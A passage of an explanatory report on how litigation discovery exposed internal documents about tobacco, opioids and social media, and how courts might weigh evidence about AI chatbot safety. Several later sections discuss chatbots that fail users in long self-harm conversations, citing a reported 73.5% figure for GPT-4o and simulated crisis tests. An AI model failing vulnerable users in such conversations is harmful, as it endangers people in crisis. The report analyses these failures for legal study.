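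In May 1997 Fitzpatrick accepted that this was enough for an initial finding. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*, he cautioned that he had not concluded that anyone had committed a crime or fraud. He estimated that one lawyer, spending five minutes on each document, would need more than six years to read the roughly 150,000 that the companies were then withholding. He therefore had the parties sort the documents into categories by subject. A special master, a lawyer whom the court had appointed to help it, would read a sample from each category and recommend what to do with the whole category.

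The companies could call witnesses and make some of their arguments in private, but they called no witnesses in the main round of hearings. After learning which documents the special master had picked at random, they quickly dropped many of their privilege claims over them. Removing those documents would have made the privilege claims in the sample look more legitimate than those in the full set, so he kept them in.

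In February 1998 the special master recommended releasing about 39,000 documents, roughly one in six of those withheld. He found that some had never been privileged and that others fell under the crime-fraud exception. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, which refused on April 6 to delay the release. Thomas Bliley, a committee chairman in Congress, had subpoenaed the same documents, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Congressman Bliley Philip Morris Collection* records that he posted them on the internet.

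Other states obtained far fewer documents this way. Florida chose twenty documents for review in its case, according to *A Survey Of Recent Developments In The Law* (Young, 1999). The companies gave up their privilege claims to seven, and the special master found that eight of the other thirteen fell under the crime-fraud exception. Minnesota obtained so many more because its judge was willing to rule by category, which also made it more likely that some properly privileged documents would be released with the rest.

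### The settlements and Judge Kessler's findings

Minnesota's case settled on May 8, 1998, just before the jury was due to begin deliberating. The state was to receive an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years, and Blue Cross $469 million over five. The settlement also kept open two document depositories, one in Minneapolis and one in England. In March, Fitzpatrick had opened more than 33 million pages to the public. Los Angeles Times' *Minnesota Ordered to Make Public 33 Million Pages of Tobacco Data* (1998) reports that the companies had asked for this, and that the state's attorney general had earlier called their request a public relations ploy. The Minnesota depository held 93 million pages when it closed 23 years later, according to SEATCA's *One final look inside the archive that exposed Big Tobacco*.

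By then, more than thirty other states had sued, and ABA Journal's *Up in Smoke* puts their combined claims at over $100 billion. In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, dissolve CTR and put their documents online. No jury decided any of the states' cases.

A judge eventually ruled on the industry's claims as a whole. The federal government sued in September 1999 under a law against organized racketeering, and the case went to trial five years later before Judge Gladys Kessler, without a jury. According to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.75 million before the trial and barred eleven of its senior executives and officers from testifying because they had violated an order to preserve evidence. The trial included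 84 live witnesses, written testimony from 162 witnesses, and 14,000 documents, according to JURIST's *DC Circuit affirms Phillip Morris case giving major victory for plaintiffs* (2009).

In August 2006 Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. She wrote that lawyers had "played an absolutely central role" at every stage (quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*). An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

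The financial result was much smaller. The government had first sought $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court decided in 2005 that the racketeering law did not allow it to collect for past wrongdoing, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. The government ended up asking for $14.5 billion for measures such as helping people quit, but Kessler concluded that she could not order those either. She did order the companies to publish corrections. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* reports that these ran in 2017 and 2018 after more appeals, which was more than sixty years after the Frank Statement.

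### Purdue and the sealed Kentucky files

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in 1996. The original label stated that the slow release was "believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug, and sales representatives told doctors that it was less addictive than other opioids. West Virginia sued over the marketing in 2001 and settled in 2004 for $10 million. The court kept the evidence sealed. In 2007 Purdue and three current and former executives pleaded guilty in federal court to charges over the drug's marketing, and the company agreed to pay $600 million. The plea established publicly that Purdue had misled doctors, but most of the underlying documents remained secret.

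Kentucky sued Purdue in October 2007. Its lawyers obtained 17 million pages of documents and, in August 2015, questioned Richard Sackler, a former Purdue president whose family controlled the company. ProPublica's *What You Should Know About Richard Sackler's Long-Sought Deposition* describes his testimony as probably the only time a member of the family had answered questions under oath about Purdue's illegal marketing. Four months later the state settled for $24 million and agreed to destroy its copies, but some of the documents remained in a sealed file at a rural courthouse.

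STAT, a health news site, asked the court in March 2016 to unseal that file. The judge agreed in May, writing that he saw "no higher value" than letting the public see the facts. Purdue appealed and lost in December 2018, then asked the state's supreme court to intervene. While that request was pending, ProPublica obtained the 337-page deposition and published it with STAT. ProPublica found emails in which Sackler supported the decision to conceal OxyContin's strength from doctors, many of whom wrongly believed that oxycodone was weaker than morphine.

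The state's supreme court declined to hear the case in August 2019, almost twelve years after Kentucky sued. Reports differ on how many pages survived. WUKY's *Court Lets Purdue Pharma Court Records Be Made Public* (2019) reports that all 17 million were on their way to the county courthouse, but ProPublica had reported that only some of them were ever in the court file. ProPublica's account fits better with the settlement, which required the state to destroy its set.

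### Pill shipments, McKinsey and the public archive

By then, thousands of cities, counties and other plaintiffs had sued opioid companies, and a federal judge in Cleveland was managing their cases together. Purdue alone had filed more than 45 million pages there in confidence. The plaintiffs had also obtained a database in which the Drug Enforcement Administration records companies' shipments of controlled drugs. *The Washington Post* and the owner of a West Virginia newspaper went to court for access, and an appeals court ruled largely in their favor in June 2019. The first data, released that July, showed that companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, and let anyone see how many had gone to a particular county.

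Other documents came from McKinsey, the consulting firm that had advised Purdue on how to "turbocharge" its sales. In 2017 its consultants suggested that Purdue pay distributors a rebate for each customer who overdosed on OxyContin, with one option set at $14,810. The slides containing this proposal became public in Purdue's bankruptcy case. In February 2021 McKinsey agreed to pay nearly all the states a total of $573 million and to let them publish its opioid files, more than 100,000 documents in all. A former senior partner later pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by destroying records about Purdue.

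The largest settlement was with three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson, which agreed in 2021 to pay up to $26 billion. Purdue's settlement took longer because in 2024 the Supreme Court rejected an earlier version that would have shielded the Sacklers from lawsuits. The replacement, which a bankruptcy judge approved in November 2025, is worth about $7.4 billion and requires the release of more than 30 million documents. UCSF and Johns Hopkins University have run a public archive of opioid documents since 2021. It includes the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Kentucky Opioid Litigation Documents*.

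In the following table, the delays run from the Frank Statement for cigarettes and from OxyContin's launch for opioids.

| Material | How it became public | Year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of pages in *Cipollone* | Court order | 1988 | 34 years |
| About 4,000 pages from Brown & Williamson | Leak | 1994 | 40 years |
| Most of the 35 million pages in Minnesota's case | Court orders | 1998 | 44 years |
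| 39,000 documents withheld as privileged | Court orders, then a congressional subpoena | 1998 | 44 years |
| Sackler's deposition | Leak, then court order | 2019 | 23 years |
| Federal pill-shipment data | Court order | 2019 | 23 years |
| McKinsey's opioid files | Settlement | 2022 | 26 years |

Leaks provided the same kind of material sooner than court orders could, but they were small, and somebody had chosen what to leak. Settlements could preserve access to documents or restrict it. Minnesota used its settlement to keep the archive open, while Kentucky agreed to destroy its copies in return for less than half a percent of what Minnesota received.

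### What the sealing cost

Nobody has measured how many people died because courts kept opioid documents secret. When West Virginia settled in 2004, opioid prescribing in the US was still rising, and it peaked in 2012. Deaths involving prescription opioids increased from about 3,400 in 1999 to about 17,000 in 2017. Evidence of deceptive marketing would have been most useful to doctors and regulators early in that period. By the time Kentucky settled in 2015, Purdue had already pleaded guilty and the danger was well known, so the later secrecy probably led to fewer deaths.

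Better evidence comes from research that used the documents. The economists Abby Alpert, William Evans, Ethan Lieber and David Powell (2022) learned from unsealed Purdue files that the company had expected few sales in five states that required doctors to use triplicate forms to prescribe drugs like OxyContin, so they compared those states with the rest. In the years after the launch, OxyContin distribution in the five states was less than half that elsewhere, and overdose deaths then grew much more slowly there for two decades. The study suggests that marketing contributed to many deaths, and researchers could not have designed it this way while the files were secret. It does not estimate the effect of sealing the files.

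Secrecy also wasted lawyers' work. Kentucky spent eight years assembling a collection of documents that other states could have used, and then had to give it up.

### Evidence of knowledge and evidence of danger

The tobacco files were excellent evidence of what the companies knew and when, but much weaker evidence that smoking kills. The British visitors reported in 1958 that American company scientists believed smoking caused cancer. Those scientists based their opinions largely on published research, so they would have been wrong if that research had been wrong.

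In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Kessler (2006) used separate headings for the scientific evidence of harm and the companies' knowledge of it. She found that from 1953 to 1964, outside evidence of harm was growing but scientists had not yet reached a consensus. She also found that the companies had recognized this evidence internally while denying it in public. For the consensus itself, she relied on the surgeon general's 1964 report, which concluded that smoking is "causally related to lung cancer in men" (quoted in Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, *Blowing Smoke*). The public had that conclusion three decades before it saw the companies' internal files.

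The files contained little about the dangers of smoking, partly because the companies had avoided finding out. Ciresi and colleagues report that Brown & Williamson and American Tobacco never did their own biological research, and that Reynolds did it for only three years. The main exceptions were documents about cigarette design, including some that described how ammonia made nicotine reach the smoker faster. Outsiders would have struggled to work that out from the finished product.

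In the opioid cases too, the company's emails and the measurements of harm were separate sources of evidence. Sackler's emails were evidence that Purdue knew doctors were mistaken about the drug, but researchers needed death certificates, medical records and data on where the pills went to find out how many patients became addicted.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

In the fictional crisis case, internal messages might prove that the developer knew its chatbot failed in long conversations, but a jury would not learn from them how often those failures led to a death.

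Epidemiologists could show that cigarettes cause lung cancer because smokers were roughly ten times as likely as nonsmokers to get it. Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million users and that 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it, which is about the US rate of 14 per 100,000. If the chatbot raised the risk by 5%, it would cause 700 more deaths a year, but users probably differ from nonusers enough in age, isolation and mental health to hide an effect of that size. A lawsuit over one death could not show whether the chatbot raises the risk either.

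Outsiders can test AI more quickly than they could test cigarettes. Cancer takes decades to develop, whereas Transluce could simulate more than 50,000 crisis conversations. But such tests measure what a chatbot writes, not how it affects the person reading it. User logs could help show those effects, so discovery might matter more for AI than it did for tobacco, by supplying evidence that a product is dangerous as well as evidence that its maker knew. The pill-shipment data are a better model for this use of discovery than the Frank Statement files. But those data existed because federal law required companies to report their shipments, and no comparable rule requires chatbot developers to report every conversation with a user in crisis.

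AI developers also publish far more about their products' faults than cigarette makers did. No tobacco company published anything like OpenAI's figure of 73.5% for GPT-4o in longer self-harm conversations. Frequent publication is not enough by itself, since Reynolds' scientists also published often, but a former employee recalled that none of what they published concerned smoking and health. Still, a developer that reports bad results leaves less for a lawsuit to expose, and what remains is often when the developer first knew. The Raines, for example, would still need to learn whether OpenAI had seen similar results before their son died.

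That openness could also make privileged documents harder to get. Minnesota persuaded the court to apply the crime-fraud exception by showing that the companies' own scientists did not believe the denials the companies had made in public for forty years. If an AI developer had disclosed most of its model's weaknesses, a plaintiff would have a much smaller contradiction to show, even if the developer had sent its worst test results through its lawyers.

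Discovery is also slow. Minnesota needed almost four years to get its 39,000 documents, even with ample funding and an unusually determined judge. Cigarettes and OxyContin were still on sale when the files came out, so the evidence could influence what smokers, doctors and regulators did about them. An AI developer may replace a model several times in four years. Documents about the old model could still help the people it harmed win compensation and show whether the company had been honest, but they would come too late to warn the model's users.

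## What discovery revealed about social media

Lawsuits over social media resemble AI cases more closely than the tobacco suits do, because the products are software that companies keep changing and the alleged harm is mostly to users' mental health, which many other things affect. The social media suits have also moved faster. A Los Angeles jury saw internal documents from Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, less than four years after California's coordinated cases began, while smokers waited decades for the cigarette makers' files.

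### Two groups of lawsuits

The main defendants are Meta, Google (which owns YouTube), TikTok, and Snap (which makes Snapchat). Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026) reported more than 6,000 suits by individuals, school districts and state attorneys general as of late May 2026. Claims Journal's *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial* (2026) reported in July that users or their families alone had filed more than 3,000 complaints.

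Two judges manage most of these cases. Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles handles the cases that teenagers, families and school districts have filed in California state court (JCCP 5255). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland handles the federal cases (MDL 3047) as a multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge does the pretrial work for similar cases from around the country. Users want compensation for their injuries. School districts want to recover what they spent on counseling and discipline, and more than 1,300 of them were awaiting trial in May. The states want penalties and changes to the apps.

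The plaintiffs are suing over features of the apps, namely endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, constant notifications, and face-altering filters. They avoid suing over users' posts because Section 230 would probably block those claims. As a result, the most useful documents in discovery were those in which staff measured or discussed a feature.

Both judges planned to start with bellwether trials, which are test trials chosen from many similar cases to show how the rest may go. In February 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the school districts' claims on summary judgment, according to AEI's *Public School Districts and Social Media Addiction*.

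### Internal documents and public statements

At a hearing on October 28, 2025, Kuhl let the plaintiffs' lawyers display documents from all four companies. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) describes their contents. YouTube's documents warned that people who watch videos to lift their mood quickly can become addicted. Meta's documents linked beauty filters to worse body dissatisfaction, and TikTok's documents described a "slot machine effect" that reduced users' control. Snap's documents linked compulsive use to "streaks", a count of the days on which users exchange messages. The companies' lawyers objected repeatedly, because Kuhl had not yet fully ruled on their request to keep the documents sealed.

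Like the tobacco files, these documents are better evidence of what staff believed than of the danger. A sentence about filters and body image could come from the company's own experiment or from an employee's summary of published psychology. An outsider would need to read the whole document to tell which.

Some of what jurors saw in Los Angeles in early 2026 conflicted more directly with a public rule, Instagram's minimum age of 13. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), Meta staff noted in one memo that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps. Another document read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." These documents suggest that Meta was studying how to attract and keep children whom its own safeguard, the minimum age, was supposed to exclude.

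Another safeguard came up in August 2026, when state attorneys general took Meta to trial before Gonzalez Rogers. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, the states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that nudges teenagers to close the app, although very few teenagers used it. A safeguard that works well for the people who use it can still have almost no overall effect if few people do. If a feature cut screen time by 30% but only 1% of teenagers turned it on, total screen time would fall by about 0.3%.

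Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, testified to the same jury that internal studies had found young users exposed to harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta acknowledged publicly. He had made a similar point to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023, citing a 2021 survey in which about one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances within the previous week.

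The public figure can be accurate despite a gap of this kind. Meta's public reports estimate what share of all views go to content that breaks its rules, while the survey asked users what had happened to them. Suppose that 0.05% of views are of harmful posts, spread evenly, and that teenagers each see 300 posts a day. About 65% of them will see at least one harmful post in a week. Both figures would be accurate, but a parent would probably learn more from the second. By the same arithmetic, a chatbot that fails in 0.3% of conversations, independently each time, will fail at least once for about 45% of users who have 200 conversations with it.

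### Meta's complaint about selective quotation

Meta disputes the plaintiffs' account of what its internal documents show. In November 2025 it accused the school districts of relying on "cherry-picked quotes" in their description of its files.

An earlier dispute shows that this complaint can have some merit. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research copied by Frances Haugen, who had recently left the company. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure described girls who already had such issues, not all teenage girls. Meta, then called Facebook, also pointed out that the research covered twelve problems. For every one except body image, girls who were struggling with it more often said that Instagram made things better than worse.

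The full research was therefore less damning than the slide, but it still contained a finding parents would have wanted to know about. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had told Congress that research showed using social apps to connect with people can have mental health benefits. That may have been true of some of the research, but he left out the bad result. The research also recorded girls' beliefs about how Instagram affected them and did not measure the effects themselves.

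Courts have a partial remedy for selective quotation. Under Federal Rule 106, if one side introduces part of a document, the other can insist on adding any other part that in fairness belongs with it. California has a similar rule. Meta could also question the documents' authors in front of the jury. These remedies help when a quotation misrepresents its document, but they help less when the plaintiffs have chosen the twenty worst documents out of millions, because the jury will never have time to read a representative sample.

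### The K.G.M. trial

The first plaintiff to reach a Los Angeles jury was Kaley, a 20-year-old woman from Chico, California, identified in court as K.G.M. She said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Of the four defendants, Snap settled on January 20, 2026, and TikTok agreed to settle a week later, hours before jury selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). Neither company disclosed its terms.

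Kaley testified that the apps had damaged her self-worth and drawn her away from friends and family. She said she would run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, and that she developed depression and body dysmorphia while comparing herself with others and using beauty filters. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, confronted Zuckerberg with a 35-foot collage of her selfies and asked how a child under 13 had been able to post so obsessively.

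Zuckerberg testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. He asked why people who were not "having a good experience" would go on using Instagram. His question assumes that people stop using things that make them unhappy, which Kaley's lawyers disputed. Public evaluations of chatbots make a similar assumption when they treat continued use or high ratings as a sign that users are well.

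Meta and Google focused their defense on causation, arguing that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental health problems. They also pointed to medical records that indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and noted that Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Before the trial, Meta's lawyer Ashley Simonsen had argued that content rather than design must explain Kaley's use of Instagram, because Facebook also has notifications and endless scrolling and Kaley was not addicted to it.

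The Facebook comparison is clever, but it is not a controlled test, because the two apps differ in many ways, including which of a teenager's friends use them. A better test would give two groups of teenagers versions of Instagram that differ only in whether they have endless scrolling. Meta can run such an experiment much more easily than a plaintiff can, which is why records of its own experiments matter so much.

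The jury had to decide whether the apps were a "substantial factor" in Kaley's problems, even if they were not the only cause or the main one. After about five weeks of evidence, including testimony from experts whom Kuhl had screened, it found for Kaley on March 25, 2026. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the jurors found Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube in ways that encouraged addictive use and contributed substantially to her harm. The case also included a claim that the companies had failed to warn her of the risks.

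The jury set compensatory damages at $3 million and assigned 70% to Meta and 30% to Google. Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that it then set punitive damages separately for each company, at $2.1 million for Meta and $900,000 for Google. This brought Meta's total to $4.2 million and Google's to $1.8 million. The punitive award is stronger evidence of the companies' conduct than the rest of the verdict, because California allows punitive damages only on "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than the preponderance of the evidence required for ordinary negligence.

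In June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July, and KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that YouTube did too. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Daily Journal that he would not give much weight to any bellwether result until the appeals courts had ruled on Section 230 and the First Amendment. Those rulings could overturn the verdict without casting doubt on the jury's findings of fact.

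### New Mexico's verdicts about false statements

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued under consumer protection law over child predators on Instagram and Facebook. He did not have to prove that an app had made a particular child depressed, so the causation defense that dominated Kaley's trial mattered much less.

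New Mexico's jury came closer to judging a safety claim, because it had to decide whether what Meta told the public matched the risks on its platforms. The damages reflect that question, so they cannot be compared with Kaley's $6 million as a measure of harm. A judge was to decide in a second phase, starting in May, whether Meta had also created a public nuisance.

In September another New Mexico jury examined Meta's public statements in more depth, in a case on different subjects. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that the jury found 26 willful lies about data privacy, hate speech, misinformation, and Facebook's investigation of outside app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on millions of Facebook users. This suggests that a jury can judge a company's statements one by one instead of giving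 a single verdict on its honesty. A court could in principle do the same with a system card, which contains dozens of separate claims.

### Cases that ended without a verdict

Most of the other test cases have settled. In the first federal one, the school district of Breathitt County, Kentucky, which has fewer than 2,000 students, asked for more than $60 million for mental health programs and lessons about online dangers. Its superintendent estimated in a deposition that social media took up about 20% of his working time. The four companies settled in May 2026, before the trial set for June 12, for about $27 million: $9 million from Meta, $8 million each from Snap and TikTok, and slightly more than $2 million from YouTube. The public knows these amounts only because Kentucky's open records laws apply to the school district. The next federal trial of this kind, involving a school district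 in Tucson, Arizona, is due in February 2027.

The second plaintiff in Los Angeles was a Florida boy known as R.K.C. He settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta in July, days before jury selection, without receiving any money from it. According to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), evidence Meta obtained through discovery indicated that R.K.C. had opened his Instagram and Facebook accounts about six months before he sued and had averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. Snap had argued from its own data that he had used Snapchat for less than four minutes in total, though his lawyers replied that he probably had other accounts.

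These records would have made it hard for R.K.C. to prove that design features caused his injuries. Discovery can test a plaintiff's story as well as a company's, and a company with detailed logs has an advantage in testing the plaintiff's. A chatbot developer would have the full text of every conversation it had not deleted. That text could help a plaintiff who had long, dangerous conversations, but it could also defeat the claim of one who had exaggerated.

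Kuhl scheduled another trial for late October. Its plaintiffs were K.D.B., an 18-year-old woman from Mississippi, and S.J., a 16-year-old girl (*Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap*, 2026). Meta settled with K.D.B. during jury selection on October 30. Snap settled with both plaintiffs on November 2, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*, so the second Los Angeles trial never reached opening statements. Of these four plaintiffs, only Kaley got a verdict. Goldman says both sides are trying to "curate" the test trials in their own favor, and that settlements "partially defeat the point" of having them. A verdict from one carefully chosen case is poor evidence of how the others would go.

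The states' federal case against Meta got further. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that the trial opened on August 18, 2026. The states told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew, and Meta called its safety practices best in class. In the second week, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion over ten years, slightly more than the profit of about $16 billion it had reported for its latest quarter. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) adds that Texas reached a separate settlement worth more than $1 billion. Kentucky had told the judge that it wanted $40 billion for itself alone. Meta denied the allegations, and the jury never decided whether its statements were false.

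But the states obtained settlement terms that a jury could not have ordered. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can lift, and a ban on showing them filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Meta must also accept an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general. It may not make further false or misleading statements about its safety features.

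The auditor resembles the outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI, but OpenAI can narrow its evaluators' access or end the arrangement, whereas a court can enforce Meta's agreement. Future statements about Instagram's safeguards may therefore get closer scrutiny than the past statements that led to the lawsuit, which the parties settled before anyone ruled on those statements.

### One person's harm and the average effect

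The March verdicts established that Meta and Google had designed their apps negligently and contributed to one woman's illness, and that Meta had misled consumers in New Mexico. They did not settle whether social media harms the average teenager.

An app can seriously harm some teenagers and still have almost no average effect. Suppose 1,000 teenagers use an app that raises the depression scores of 20 of them by 10 points each and lowers the scores of the other 980 by 0.2 points. The average changes by 0.004 points, which no study could detect. A researcher who reports no average effect would be right, and so would a jury that finds the app seriously harmed one of the 20. But the jury's finding would not show whether the app harmed 20 teenagers or 200, which a regulator would need to know when setting rules for everyone.

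The companies' claim that science has not proved harm has the opposite weakness. Even if it is correct about averages, it does not rebut a plaintiff's claim that she was unusually vulnerable and that the company knew about users like her. Internal studies can provide evidence about both average effects and effects on vulnerable users if they measure many users and report results for vulnerable groups separately. Few of the documents shown in court so far appear to be such studies. Most of the quoted ones are warnings, plans or usage figures.

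### Whistleblowers and the speed of disclosure

Whistleblowers made some of the most important findings public before any court did. Haugen's material, which included a 2019 slide on body image, became public in September 2021, about two years after the slide was made. Béjar's 2021 survey also took about two years to become public. Courts took longer. The coordinated cases in Los Angeles began in October 2022, and the hearing at which Kuhl let lawyers display documents from all four companies came three years later. Jurors in Oakland did not hear the states' evidence until August 2026, about seven years after the body image slide.

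The whistleblowers may have helped bring about the lawsuits. The states began investigating Meta in 2021 and sued in 2023, according to CyberInsider. Haugen's disclosures gave the states specific research to ask for, and plaintiffs suing an AI developer often don't have such leads.

Courts also compelled documents from three companies besides Meta and put Zuckerberg and Mosseri on the witness stand, where opposing lawyers could ask about particular sentences. A company can respond to a leak with a press release, but these executives had to answer under oath. Meta's lawyers could also challenge Béjar's account.

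Employees of AI developers could provide similar early warnings, but the law protects them unevenly. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. An employee with evidence like Haugen's, about a product that harms users one at a time, would have to rely on other laws.

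## Getting expert evidence on AI safety before a jury

Jurors can read a chatbot's replies for themselves, but they can't learn from one conversation how often it gives such replies, or whether those replies can make a suicidal person worse. The parties need experts for that, and the judge's decision about which experts the jury will hear can end a case. In 2023 a federal judge in New York excluded five experts who linked acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, to autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). About 550 lawsuits then failed without a trial. In July 2026 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived the litigation in *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026), holding that the judge should have admitted three of the five.

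### How the federal test developed

The oldest American test for scientific evidence comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court excluded the results of an early lie detector because the method had not "gained general acceptance" in its field. New York, Illinois and some other states still use this test. It can exclude a sound new method because most specialists have not heard of it yet.

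In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye* in federal courts. The judge must now find that expert testimony is relevant and reliable. The Court suggested that judges assess reliability by asking whether anyone can test the expert's method and has done so, whether it has gone through peer review, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. An expert can fall short on one of these and still testify.

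Four years later, *General Electric v. Joiner* allowed judges to reject an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. It also required appeals courts to defer equally to rulings that admit experts and rulings that exclude them. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the screening to all experts, including engineers and people who rely mainly on experience. An expert has to be as rigorous in court as specialists in the same field are in their ordinary work.

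Rule 702 now contains most of this. Besides showing that the expert is qualified, the side offering the testimony must show that it is more likely than not that

- (a) the expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) the expert used reliable principles and methods; and
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

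The rule has included the words "more likely than not" since December 2023. The committee that drafted the change explained that many courts had wrongly let juries decide whether an expert had enough data and had applied the method properly.

*Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (Christen, 2025), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers California and eight other western states, shows how strict the screening can be. Peter Engilis sprayed the weedkiller Roundup around his homes for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. His expert, an oncologist, used differential etiology, a standard method of listing the possible causes, ruling out those the evidence does not support, and choosing the most likely of the rest. The oncologist ruled out obesity because a fact sheet of unclear origin listed Engilis as "negative" for it.

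At a hearing before the judge, Monsanto's lawyer showed the oncologist medical records that listed Engilis's body mass index as about 33. Anything over 30 counts as obese, but the oncologist admitted that he could not say whether Engilis was obese. He then argued that obesity does not cause this cancer, and mentioned an article he had found on Google the night before. His written report included neither the argument nor the article, and federal rules generally limit experts to what their reports disclose. The judge excluded the oncologist's opinion, and Engilis lost the case because he had no other evidence that Roundup had caused his own cancer.

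Christen upheld the ruling and confirmed that there is no presumption in favor of admitting experts. She explained that the issue was whether the oncologist had a sufficient basis for calling Engilis "not obese", not whether Engilis was obese. So the exclusion did not show that Roundup was harmless to him. The same appeals court had earlier upheld a verdict for another Roundup user, Edwin Hardeman, whose experts had relied on studies of people, animals and cells. An excluded opinion may well be true, and a better-prepared expert may get it admitted in a later case.

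Someone who tests a chatbot should put everything in the written report, including the model version, the prompts, the settings, the grading rules and the reasons for choosing them. An explanation first given under cross-examination may come too late.

### Which side the screening burdens

Both sides' experts have to satisfy the same rule, but excluding an expert usually hurts the plaintiff more, because the plaintiff can rarely prove causation without one. A defendant whose expert is excluded can still argue that the plaintiff has not proved its case.

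Early research on *Daubert* points in the same direction. *Navigating Expert Reliability* (2000), by the law professor D. Michael Risinger, compared published decisions in civil and criminal cases. Civil defendants won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost their challenges to prosecution experts. Published decisions are not a random sample, because some experts are so strong that nobody challenges them and some rulings are never published. Still, the wording of the rule can't easily explain the gap, because it is the same for both kinds of case.

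The choice between *Frye* and *Daubert* may matter less than lawyers assume. Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon reasoned in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (2005) that if defendants thought *Daubert* was stricter, they would move cases to federal court more often from states that still used *Frye*, but they found no such pattern. Judges' grasp of science may matter more. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001) and found that only about 4% showed a clear understanding of an error rate. Judges have had more training and practice in the twenty-plus years since these studies, but an AI case may depend on error rates that even specialists dispute.

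### California's test and the social media experts

The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in California state court, where Rule 702 does not apply. Under the main precedent there, *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), judges must exclude an opinion if experts could not reasonably rely on its sources, if those sources do not support the reasoning, or if the opinion is speculative. Judges must not choose between competing experts. California also still requires general acceptance for new scientific techniques, which a developer might use to challenge an unfamiliar way of testing AI.

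Judge Carolyn Kuhl applied *Sargon* in September 2025, before the K.G.M. trial. The plaintiffs had offered eleven experts on general causation, meaning whether social media can cause the kinds of harm they alleged. Mekelburg (2025) reports in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* that Kuhl let ten of them testify but barred them all from discussing the companies' intent.

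The companies' broadest objection was that no expert could separate the effects of an app's features from the effects of users' posts, for which Section 230 protects the companies. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Kuhl replied that an expert on general causation only has to show that a feature can cause a kind of harm, not that it is the only possible cause. She compared this to the case of an employee who becomes depressed after being wrongfully fired during a divorce. Juries regularly decide how much of such a depression the employer caused. She added that many of the studies linked social media use to poor mental health regardless of what the young people were viewing, which suggested that features common to the apps were responsible.

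Kuhl took her approach from *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a California appeals court reinstated testimony from experts who blamed diesel exhaust for a railroad worker's lymphoma. No published study had reached that conclusion about that cancer. The court reasoned that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose the chance to have their case heard because the research is unfinished. People harmed by chatbots are in a similar position, since there has been little time for long-term studies.

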